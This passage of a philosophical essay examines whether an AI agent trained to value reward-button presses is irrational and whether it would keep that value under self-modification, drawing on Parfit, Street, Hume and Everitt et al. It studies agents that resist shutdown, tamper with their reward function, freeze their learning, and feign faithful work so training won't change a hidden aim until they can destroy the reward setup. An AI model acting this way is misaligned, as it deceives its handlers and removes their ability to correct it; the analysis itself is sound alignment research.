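Wentworth compared values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but a viewer can still learn about it and predict that a spot on its skin will be there in the next frame. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer should conclude that the television is faulty. Wentworth accepted that the data may never settle some disputes about values, so two people with similar rewards might differ because they started with different priors. He also allowed that a brain could model its values in this way even if the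 model described nothing. His example was a program built to believe that it inhabits a simple simulated world. Given pictures from a webcam, it would keep looking for that world's objects in them.

Another commenter doubted that people discover their values at all. If you are disappointed by something you expected to enjoy, you have learned about the thing, and if you stop caring about a teenage ideal, your values have changed. On that view, the presses gave Byrnes's agent a new value rather than revealing one it already had.

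If Wentworth and Lorell are right, how the agent interprets the short circuit depends on its prior. One agent may treat the shorted wire as a malfunction and ignore the 1s. Another, with the same history and the same wiring diagram, may treat the current as what matters and the button as incidental, and conclude that it had valued the current all along. Inspecting the wire further would not show which agent was right.

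## Radio Man, the saucer of mud and Future-Tuesday Indifference: whether a strange final value can be irrational

A critic could accept that Byrnes's agent has no false beliefs about buttons, wires or its own desires, and still call it irrational for caring about a button press more than anything else. Hume would have disagreed, since he says in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of a finger. He thought a desire could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person has chosen means that won't work, and that even then the fault lies in the belief.

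By Hume's standard, the agent could be irrational in writing apps for an owner who never presses the button, but not in wanting presses. Several later philosophers thought this standard far too lenient and argued against it by describing people who want very odd things.

### Radio Man

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He didn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he saw nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. Philosophers now call the character Radio Man.

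Radio Man has a desire if a desire is just a disposition to change the world in a certain way. If desires give people reasons simply by being desires, he has a reason to turn on radios. Quinn thought he obviously has no such reason, and concluded that acting on a desire makes sense only if the person sees something good in what they want.

Byrnes's agent seems less mechanical than Radio Man, since it can make a year-long plan and protect a wire. But better planning doesn't answer Quinn's objection. If Radio Man opened a factory to have more silent radios to turn on, he would be much more capable, but the factory would be as pointless as turning on the first radio.

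A more promising difference is that the agent scores and compares futures before it acts, whereas Radio Man has no opinion on whether a world with more radios playing would be better. If a judgement only has to rank outcomes and guide choices, giving a press a score of 0.875 is enough to count as judging it good. T. M. Scanlon's account requires more, because part of wanting something, on his view, is that there *seem* to be reasons for it. The score makes the agent pursue a press, but it doesn't represent anything about the press that counts in its favour.

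Some philosophers think Radio Man lacks a feeling of attraction to radios, and that a desire gives someone a reason only if it disposes them to feel such attraction. On this view, whether the agent resembles Radio Man would depend on whether it is conscious. Byrnes expects brain-like agents to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness, so *Reward button alignment* asks whether the scheme is cruel. It compares the scheme to getting a person addicted to a drug and then offering a hit only in return for obedience. Byrnes wonders whether designers could make the agent glad when the button is pressed without making it very anxious when it isn't. An agent that felt glad would be quite unlike Radio Man, even though its attachment to the button would be just as odd as his to radios.

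Humeans can also question what the example proves. Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios but doesn't judge it good to do so, and he seems to have no reason to do it. This suggests that a reason requires an evaluation, but it doesn't show that an evaluation is enough. Perhaps a reason requires both a desire and an evaluation, in which case an agent with both would have a reason to seek button presses.

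### The saucer of mud

Anscombe had made a similar point in *Intention*. A man says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought that we can't make sense of this until he tells us what is desirable about the mud. E. J. Bond's article *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her two conditions. The man must see the mud "under the aspect of some good", and what he has in mind must really be "one of the many forms of good", although he may be wrong that the mud has it.

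Such questions come to an end. If a farmer wants a Jersey cow because a farm like his could use one, it would be silly to ask what is good about having something the farm could use. It would be just as silly to ask a woman who has just said she enjoys concerts why she wants to go to one.

The agent might answer that a press is good because it brings reward. This is easy to understand, but it contradicts the agent's position. If reward is what makes a press good, the press is only a means to reward, and the agent should short the wire instead.

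The agent might say instead that it enjoys seeing the button pressed. Anscombe accepts enjoyment as a final answer to why someone wants something. This answer doesn't commit the agent to bypassing the button and using the wire directly, because someone who enjoys concerts doesn't have to want that enjoyment by any available means. But the agent can give this answer honestly only if it enjoys something.

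Perhaps the agent can't say what is good about a press. Anscombe would then object that we don't yet understand it as wanting presses. That is hard to maintain about an agent that writes apps and bargains with its owner for presses, since anyone who assumes that it wants them can predict its behaviour very well. Anscombe herself concedes that a man who fetches objects, keeps them near him and fiercely guards them is starting to make sense as somebody who wants to own them, however idiotic he may be. The agent guards its wire in much the same way. We can therefore recognise that it wants presses, but we still don't know what is good about them, so the agent doesn't meet her second condition.

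A Humean will reply that everyone eventually runs out of reasons. Most people couldn't say what is bad about agony except that it is agony. We accept that answer because we also hate agony, and reject the agent's because we don't care about buttons. Anscombe therefore needs her second condition, that only certain things are really forms of good, and a Humean won't grant it.

The agent cares about a press only if the button is connected to its reward signal, but it need not be confused or care only about reward. Its desire can have the same structure as that of a footballer who wants to score goals that count. Putting the ball in the net after the whistle means nothing to her, and she wouldn't be pleased if somebody added a goal to the scoreboard during the night. She wants the ball in the net *and* the goal on the board, and the second is worthless to her without the first. However, she can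 explain that a goal that counts is good because it takes skill and helps her side win a contest, while the agent has no such explanation for wanting a press that counts.

### Pain on a Tuesday

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) contains the best-known attempt to show that a desire can be irrational without any false belief. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would, and he knows in advance that he will. He also knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

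Parfit also describes someone with Within-a-Mile Altruism, who cares about people less than a mile away and not at all about those just beyond. In a 2007 blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires*, the philosopher Richard Chappell says he thinks such preferences are ad hoc and fail to treat like cases alike. A more coherent set of desires would count pleasure on a future Tuesday the same as pleasure on any other day.

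If irrationality is a failure to treat like cases alike, the agent has a good defence. The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference cares about pain in general but makes an exception for future Tuesdays. Byrnes's agent doesn't care about reward in general. It refuses a short circuit because a short circuit isn't a button press, just as a stamp collector turns down a coin. It would resemble the man if it cared about reward in general and accepted it through a radio link or altered code, but refused it through a short circuit.

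Within-a-Mile Altruism is a more awkward comparison, because the agent also has to draw a boundary somewhere between pressing an intact button and pinching two bare wires. If it valued a press at 1 with or without the plastic cap, but at 0 once the housing came off, it would resemble a man who helps someone 1,759 yards away and ignores someone 1,761 yards away. But a learned value function can decline gradually instead, from 1 for an ordinary press to perhaps 0.7 without the cap and 0.2 without the housing.

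Parfit himself doesn't think coherence can explain what is wrong with the man. In a passage from his later book *On What Matters*, quoted in *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), he says that a preference draws an arbitrary distinction when no fact about the two things gives us a reason to prefer one of them. To apply this test, we have to know which facts give people reasons, and we can't learn that by checking whether someone's desires fit together. Parfit therefore denies that the man can count as arbitrary under a purely procedural theory of rationality, one concerned only with how a person forms and combines desires.

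The agent does worse on Parfit's test. If nothing about a press makes it worth having, the agent's preference for a press over a short circuit is arbitrary. The opposite preference is also arbitrary unless something about a stream of 1s makes it worth having, so failing Parfit's test doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the short circuit.

The agent can't plead ignorance either. Parfit (2001) holds that facts determine what we have reason to do, while our beliefs determine what it is rational for us to do. If he wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. An agent that works for a press, unaware that a cleaner has unplugged the button's wire, is in the same position. But Byrnes's agent knows the relevant facts, and Parfit thinks that for someone who knows them, what is rational matches what there is reason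 to do. On his view, if presses are worthless, it is irrational for this agent to want them for their own sake.

Parfit's example still gets much of its force from the agony the man has arranged for himself on Tuesday, which he will hate. We all know what agony is like, so his choice seems crazy before we have any theory about why. By contrast, an agent that turns down a short circuit need not suffer as a result.

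### Rawls's grass-counter and Street's eccentric

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls admits that we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man might be neurotic and count grass to avoid other people. But if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no practical way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good. This follows because Rawls defines a person's good in terms of the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection with full information.

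The agent's life is similar to the grass-counter's, with apps in place of mathematics and button presses in place of counting grass. But unlike the grass-counter, who enjoys counting, the agent may enjoy nothing. Rawls also assumes that nobody can change the man, whereas a gnawed wire could change the agent in a second. If the grass-counter could be changed, under Rawls's definition we would presumably ask which plan he would choose after reflection. Byrnes thinks the agent would choose the button.

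Rawls's claim is also limited to what is good *for* this man. It doesn't imply that grass-counting is valuable to anyone else or that he is entitled to drive families out of the park. Similarly, pressing the button could be good for the agent even if it had no right to seize the button.

Sharon Street goes further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what a person has reason to do depends entirely on what follows from their own values, so the man who ignores future Tuesdays makes no mistake if he is fully coherent. Street thinks he seems irrational because we imagine an ordinary human being with one peculiar habit. An ordinary man who had booked an agonising operation for a Tuesday would lie awake on Monday night and wish he hadn't. A man who felt no such dread or regret would be very unlike the people we know, and it is much less obvious that he would be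 making a mistake.

Street's defence depends on how we fill in the story. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, discusses a version Street considers, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets his decision all through Tuesday. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, and the earlier ones may plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. Chappell agrees that such a change complicates the example, and argues for a reading that Street does not consider.

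The agent has a similar conflict, since it guards the wire today against a possible later self that would love short circuits and neglect the button. But the man comes to oppose his earlier self every week, while the agent would do so only if the wire were shorted. If the wire is never shorted, the agent's values can stay consistent over time.

Street's defence protects only coherent agents. If an agent insists that it cares only about presses but would short the wire if that produced enough pulses, she can criticise it as inconsistent without appealing to objective value. But she has no grounds for criticising an agent that values only presses and knows it.

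A critic might instead attack the value's origin, on the grounds that the agent loves a red button only because its designers happened to use one, and would love a bell if they had used that. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, rate evolutionary debunking arguments among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing one's values. Someone making such an argument claims that evolution would have given us a certain value whether or not it was correct, so our holding it is poor evidence that the value is correct.

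This is a serious problem for an agent that believes it has *discovered* that presses are good, since its training would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. The problem is much smaller if the agent simply wants presses. Street made a similar evolutionary argument against moral realists in 2006 and concluded that we should give up realism. An agent that follows her can accept the full account of how training made it want presses and still want them.

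### Counting sand grains with great intelligence

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), may look like another defence of the agent. It says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the agent could be a brilliant engineer and want only button presses.

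The orthogonality thesis doesn't say that an agent who values pressing the button above all else would be rational. Bostrom mentions Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference but doesn't decide whether the man is irrational, because his argument requires only that such a man could be intelligent. It is therefore a mistake to infer from "a clever agent could want this" that there is no rational objection to wanting it. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people misuse the thesis in another way, by starting from the modest claim that a clever machine *could* have a hostile goal and then treating the danger as more likely than that claim justifies.

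Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence. They accept that skill at reaching goals is compatible with any goal, but argue that a machine with general intelligence could also think about its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to count sand grains could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop.

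Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program. According to the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason to allow it the first kind of thought but not the second. Byrnes's reader asked why a clever agent's concern should stop at the button rather than extend to the wire, and Müller and Cannon could likewise ask why it should stop at the wire.

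The mathematician Olle Häggström answers them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible. He agrees that a superintelligent machine can *consider* any thought that we can, but whether it will *accept* the thought depends on whether it finds the thought true. More intelligence, for example, makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "leads to more presses" to our agent, it will judge that nothing is more important than presses, and great intelligence will only help it see this.

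Häggström anticipates the complaint that he has defined "important" in terms of the agent's own goal. He says that for the agent to give up its goal because of an objective morality, such a morality must exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical about it but gives no number. As an illustration, if each claim independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

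Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that people revise their goals. By their account, people often do so when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Byrnes's recipe removes or weakens the drives that could compete with the button, so his agent would have few occasions to reflect in this way. Häggström suggests that people are flexible partly because they don't know what they want. He compares a machine with a single goal to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot.

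His reply, however, is mostly about what the agent would do. A realist needs all three parts of the Tall Order to predict that the agent will abandon the button, but only the first to say that the agent is wrong. The first part is that there are objective truths about what matters and that they don't favour button presses. The agent might never discover these truths, or it might learn them and carry on. Häggström's argument gives us reason to expect that the agent would keep its goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is beyond criticism.

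### Where the theories disagree

The table applies each theory to an agent that has no false beliefs about the wiring and wants presses of its wired-up button for their own sake. It also includes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, because hedonism is the theory most likely to favor pressing the button.

| Theory | What gives the agent a reason | Pressing the button | Shorting the wire |
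|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Reason doesn't set ends, so the agent starts from what it wants | Beyond rational criticism as an end | A poor means to what the agent wants |
| Street | The agent's own values, if they are coherent | The agent has a reason to bring it about | The agent has a reason to prevent it |
| Rawls, on what is good for someone | The plan it would choose after full reflection | Good for the agent, if it would choose it | Bad for the agent, if it would choose the button |
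| Quinn and Anscombe | Something good that it sees in the thing | No reason until it can say what is good about a press | No reason until it can say what is good about the signal |
| Parfit | Facts about the thing that make it worth wanting | No reason, if presses are worthless in themselves | No reason, if the signal is worthless in itself |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Good only as a source of pleasure | Better than the button, if the signal produces more pleasure |

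Street and Parfit can agree on every fact about the agent. They disagree about whether something can give an agent a reason if the agent would never care about it, however clearly and consistently it thought. Parfit thinks it can, so he can say that a perfectly coherent agent wants the wrong thing. Street thinks it can't, which leaves her no standard by which such an agent could be wrong. The odd characters in these examples don't settle the dispute, because each side can describe all of them consistently. They do show that Street has to accept that a man who coherently arranges his own agony may be making no mistake, and that Parfit has to explain what makes a fact a reason for someone it could never move.

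The same disagreement affects the critic who thinks the agent should value the signal in the wire instead of the button. Of the theories in the table, only hedonism could recommend the short circuit to this agent, and only if the agent is conscious and the signal feels good to it. But a learning process can receive a number without any accompanying feeling, in which case a hedonist has no more reason to recommend the 1s than the presses.

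## The chess player that can rewrite its own goal: whether the value survives self-modification

Even if nobody can fault the agent for wanting button presses, it might stop wanting them once it understood its own code and could edit it. Byrnes doubts that it would. The usual argument for his view predates his button example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can predict that he would then kill people, and he doesn't currently want anyone killed. He would be content with his new desires afterwards, but that doesn't make the pill more attractive to him now.

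In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue the same one. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, points out that by "drive" he meant a tendency and not anything psychological. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* has a related safeguard. This agent may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility.

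*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on work by Totschnig, spells out the argument's two conditions. The machine must care only about maximising its current utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict which of its actions would alter that function. An agent that fails either condition may not preserve its goal.

### A chess program with a bug

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that makes its own utility function return 1 whatever happens. After that, its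 only remaining task is to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

In their model, the agent makes two choices at every step. It picks an ordinary action, and it picks the utility function that it will use from the next step on. If it picks the function it already has, it hasn't modified itself. (A second version of the model lets the agent change its *policy*, the rule that selects its actions, and leaves the utility function alone.)

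Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on how it adds up future utility. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Let u₀ be the utility function the agent has today and uₖ the one it will have k steps from now.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each later step with whatever utility function it will have at that step. It adds up γᵏ · uₖ(what happens at step k).

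An *ignorant* agent scores every step by today's function, u₀, adding up γᵏ · u₀(what happens at step k). But it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself.

A *realistic* agent also scores every step by today's function, but it expects the modified version of itself to be doing the choosing.

Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 14) that a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total utility, 1/(1 − γ), by setting its utility to 1 at every step. This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. After the change, it might not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

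Theorem 15 compares two policies that act identically in the world but make different self-modifications at one step. An ignorant agent gives both the same value. It therefore has no reason either to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and may wreck itself by accident. One of the paper's examples of unintended self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

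Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by its original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that would do worse after some observation it might receive. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its old policy, which would do at least as well after every observation and better after that one. Adopting the new policy therefore has a lower value, so an agent that chooses optimally doesn't adopt it.

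Hibbard had already proved a similar result, Proposition 4. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, he assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, and showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent. This leaves open whether other policies that the agent rates equally highly do modify it. An ignorant agent also has an optimal policy that leaves it unmodified, along with others that modify it harmfully. Theorem 16 covers *all* the optimal policies of a realistic agent, so it rules out harmful modifications however the agent breaks ties.

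### The rewrite, scored three ways

This example gives the same three agents a red button and uses invented numbers. A press is worth 1, honest work brings an average of 0.6 presses per step, and γ is 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an agent that keeps its value scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent could instead rewrite its value to "everything is worth 1" and then idle. In the model, an agent can rewrite itself while taking an ordinary action, so the table counts only the steps after the rewrite.

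| Agent | Scores later steps by | Expects later choices to come from | Keep the value | Rewrite it, then idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The value it will have then | Its present policy, or the modified one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present value | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present value | The modified agent | 6 | 0 |

The realistic agent can also calculate the 10. It knows that its later self would be perfectly satisfied, but it sees that self as an agent that no longer gets any presses. The ignorant agent gets 6 because it imagines itself writing apps as usual after the rewrite.

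Byrnes's agent is closest to the realistic one, because it scores plans by its current learned value function and its world model includes itself. In the grid world described earlier, the rock collector that avoided its user planned like a realistic agent, and the diamond collector that accepted the correction planned like an ignorant one. An ignorant button agent would therefore be easier to correct, but it might also delete the value it places on the button by mistake.

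Byrnes expects advanced agents to prefer keeping their values. Theorem 16 suggests that the button agent doesn't need a separate preference for this. If it wants presses and can foresee that rewriting its goal would lead to fewer of them, it already has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a general penalty on self-modification would also discourage harmless changes, such as making the code run faster.

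But the theorem gives a stronger guarantee about the agent's conduct than about its value. The agent could halve the score it gives to everything and still choose the same plans. It could even come to care about hands touching the button instead of presses, provided it was certain that every touch would be a press in any future it would actually reach. The realistic agent scores both changes at 6, the same as keeping the value, and may make either. Someone who asks whether the *value* is reflectively stable might not be satisfied with an agent that behaves the same but cares about something else.

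Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Suppose instead that an agent is considering a rewrite that would raise its press rate from 0.6 to 0.66 a step, but has a probability q of wiping out its interest in the button. The rewrite scores (1 − q) × 6.6, which beats the score of 6 for staying unchanged whenever q is below about 9%. So a realistic agent will accept a 5% risk of losing its value in return for more presses. After five such upgrades, it has only a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of still wanting presses. A Gödel machine wouldn't necessarily be safer, since it has to prove only that the rewrite raises its *expected* utility.

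### A value that mentions the agent's own wiring

Everitt and colleagues assume that utilities are *modification-independent*, meaning that they depend only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on how it has changed itself. A utility function that counts chess victories meets this condition. The button agent's utility function doesn't, because it assigns value to a press only if the button is connected to the agent's own reward signal, and the agent can change that connection by editing its software. If it made its learning process read from a different socket, the value of a press would fall from 1 to 0, even though nobody had touched the button or the wire.

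So the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In this example the violation makes the agent more cautious, since unplugging itself from the button would be a loss in its own right. But the violation can also encourage tampering. Suppose the agent values the press of *any* button wired to its reward signal, and counts a step as worth 1 if at least one such press occurs. The building has a busy lift, and the agent could edit its reward function to take input from the lift's buttons. If that raised the chance of a wired-up press to 0.95 a step, the agent would score 9.5 with the edit and 6 without it. It would tamper with its own reward function because it values presses of wired-up buttons, and it would still value them afterwards. An agent that cared only about the original button would gain nothing from the edit.

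Modification-independence also requires that what the agent expects to observe after an action not depend on what it has done to its own code. This fails if the owner can read the code. Suppose she dislikes the agent's obsession with the button and would press the button more often, 0.9 times a step, for an agent that loved good work instead. A realistic agent would score rewriting itself this way at 9 and do it, because the change rates better than staying the same under the value it has now. The privacy assumption in the later work by Everitt and colleagues excludes such cases.

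Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives a purer example, about an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. She repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one makes her want only to push the left. If she kept her present desire, she could never push the left button. The best way to satisfy that desire is therefore to let it change, because she will then alternate between the buttons, starting with the left, and push left five times in ten turns.

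These examples are exceptions that depend on an unusual link between having a goal and achieving it. The red button creates an ordinary link as long as nobody reads the agent's code, because the agent has to want presses to keep working for them.

### An agent that would rather stop learning

A further difficulty is that the button agent's values keep changing anyway. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. In their framework, a program that changes its preferences through experience is still following one policy, which takes its whole history as input. We can therefore describe the button agent in two ways, which have different consequences.

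If an agent's utility is the reward it receives, and learning is only a means of getting it, then Theorem 16 implies that the agent will keep pursuing reward, and it has no reason to avoid the short circuit. If its utility is instead its current learned value function, the theorem implies that it will keep valuing button presses, but every update to that function then counts as a change of goal. Byrnes's agent chooses by its learned value function, so the second description fits it better.

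Everitt and colleagues warn about this second kind of agent in their list of unsolved problems. A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also switch off its exploration, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

To see how strong the motive could be, suppose, again with invented numbers, that after each step there is a 1% chance that a mouse shorts the wire and the agent comes to love short circuits and neglect the button. The expected number of presses, discounted as before, falls from 6 to 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 5.5. If the agent froze its learned value function, a short circuit would no longer change what it wanted, and it could repair the wire. The drawback is that it could no longer learn from disappointment that it had misunderstood some aspect of the button.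 But freezing would still increase the expected total if the agent could get more than about 0.55 presses a step.

An agent that can edit its own code might therefore stop its values from updating, a step Byrnes was reluctant to recommend to designers. His account of the button relies on continuous learning to remove the agent's stray tastes and on cybersecurity to keep the agent away from its code. If the agent got past that security, its attachment to the button might be stable only because it had stopped the learning.

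If this agent shuts down its learning process, the button will be connected to something that no longer learns, and it isn't obvious that the button will still count as wired-up. One agent might think that the copper wire is what matters. Another might think the button has to be connected to something that can learn, and prefer to keep learning and risk the mouse. All the presses that trained the agent happened while it was learning, so its history fits both views.

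### Habits learned on the way to the button

An agent that froze its values would freeze all of them, including any it had picked up while working toward the button press. One reader of *Reward button alignment* thought the scheme would probably work, but their biggest remaining doubt was whether a reflective agent would also endorse these acquired habits.

The reader thought the answer depended on how the learned value function evaluates a plan. If the world model forecasts the number of presses and the value function just reads off that number, the agent has only one thing to endorse. If the value function instead directly scores promising features of a plan, such as "this would teach me something useful", the agent has several values, though they all came from a single source.

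Suppose, as another invented example, that the agent gives a press a value of 1 and a new fact a value of 0.3, because new facts have often led to presses. With both tastes, it gets 0.5 presses and one new fact per step. If it deleted its taste for facts, it would stop spending time on them and get 0.6 presses per step. Over ten steps, deletion yields 6 presses and keeping both tastes yields 5, so an agent that counted only presses would delete the taste for facts. If the agent counts everything it currently values, keeping both tastes is worth (0.5 + 0.3) × 10 = 8 and deletion is worth 6, so it keeps both. Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent preserves whatever it uses to judge the future, but the theorem doesn't settle which of these two calculations that is.

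Elsewhere in the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes distinguishes between enjoying something for its own sake and doing it only as a means, which could help the agent sort out its values. When he walks upstairs to fetch a sweater, he doesn't enjoy the stairs for their own sake, and he knows that climbing them is only a means. He thinks at least some model-based agents can know this kind of thing explicitly. An agent that knew it wanted facts only as a means to button presses could delete its curiosity without regret. But people often start doing something as a means and end up caring about it for its own sake, and knowing how the interest began doesn't always end it.

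The reader also raised a more sinister possibility. An agent might acquire some other aim and decide to keep predicting and pursuing presses faithfully, so that training wouldn't alter that aim, until it could destroy the whole reward setup. The reader asked whether the learned value function would give this plan a low value because it eventually leads to few presses. If the function gave most weight to presses in the near future, it would rate the plan very highly. The agent's handlers would also see plenty of apps and presses, and might conclude that the value it placed on the button was completely stable.

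### Dropping a goal without failing at it

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that gave up its goal wouldn't be irrational. The earlier arguments were instead about what certain agents would do. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. The usual case for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality.

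Their argument applies to the button as follows. On Monday the agent wants presses and does the work that brings them. That night it deletes the desire. On Tuesday the owner offers to press the button in return for an app, and the agent declines because it no longer wants presses. At no point does the agent fail to take the means required by a goal it has at the time.

The conclusion is less strange given what means-rationality is commonly thought to demand. On the *wide-scope* view, you must either intend the necessary means to your end or not intend the end. Someone who wants to run a marathon but can't face the training may therefore give up on the marathon. The philosopher Jonathan Way defends this view against several objections in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*.

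The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes one complaint about the view, that it treats all ways of resolving incoherence alike. An agent might want the button pressed and believe it must write an app to get that, yet not be writing one. It could become coherent by starting to write, by no longer wanting the press, or by talking itself out of the belief that the app is necessary, but the last seems much less rational than the other two.

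The most direct objection to Southan, Ward and Semler is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday, not on Tuesday, where they look for it. On Monday night the agent still wants future button presses, and it knows it will get none on Tuesday unless it keeps wanting them. Keeping the desire is therefore a necessary means to something it wants at that moment. If it deletes the desire, it rejects that means while it still has the goal.

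The three philosophers anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your end later, as when an agent smashes its keyboard on Monday while still planning to write apps on Tuesday. But they think the case is different when the means given up is the goal itself. The failure can then occur only after the goal is gone, so it isn't a failure to achieve any goal the agent still has. Their critics answer that means-rationality concerns whether you take the necessary means, regardless of when the failure occurs, and an agent that gives up its goal on Monday has neglected one of those means.

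The critics seem to have the better of this exchange. Suppose a mother wants her children to be provided for after her death and knows they will get nothing unless she signs a will. She will have no goals by the time they go without, but leaving the will unsigned is still irrational, because she wants *now* for them to be provided for *then*. If the agent likewise wants the button to be pressed on Tuesday, and not merely whatever it happens to want on Tuesday, deleting that desire looks like the same kind of mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler could reply that the will is an external means and the goal isn't, but they would have to explain why that matters, since the timing of the failure is the same in both cases.

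Another objection is that their argument works only for a very short-sighted agent. An agent that cares only about today's presses loses nothing by deleting the desire tonight, but it loses 6 if it cares about the total over its whole future. The philosophers don't accept that they have assumed short-sightedness. An agent could foresee every press it would miss and regard those misses as irrelevant because it would no longer want the presses. They claim only that an agent that reasoned this way would break no rule of means-rationality, not that agents will do so.

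Some desires do work that way, and Parfit called them conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to eat cake tomorrow may not mind missing it if the craving has passed by then, because she wants cake only if she still feels like it. A button agent with such a desire would care only about avoiding steps in which it wants a press and doesn't get one. At 0.6 presses a step, this happens in 0.4 of the steps, for a discounted total of 4. Deleting the desire would reduce that total to 0, so the agent would have good reason to do it.

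Training is unlikely to produce this attitude, though. The agent's value function was fitted to rewards, and a step without a press brought a reward of 0 whether or not the agent wanted to press. The earliest presses brought a reward of 1 even though the agent had no interest in buttons yet. A value function that fits these rewards gives a future without presses a score of 0, however contented the agent would be in it.

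A critic may also doubt that an agent really had a goal if it can see that deleting the goal would prevent its achievement, yet has no inclination to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* reports the suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or desire anything, which would support the critic. Southan, Ward and Semler use a broader definition, on which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about. They want it to cover superintelligent machines that might be quite unlike people and might be less committed to their goals.

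They also point out that a machine may have no well-being. A person who abandons a goal may make her life worse, which would be a different kind of mistake. If the button agent feels nothing, it can't make that mistake. If it is glad when somebody presses the button, as Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent might be, it could have a self-interested reason to keep wanting presses. But the same reason might favour a different desire that is easier to satisfy.

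Gandhi is a poor guide to this dispute. He refuses the pill partly because he believes that killing is wrong and would be just as wrong if he came to enjoy it. That belief gives him a non-instrumental reason not to become a killer. The button agent, as Byrnes describes it, may lack such a reason, because it needn't think that a world without presses would wrong anybody.

### Would keep it, or must keep it

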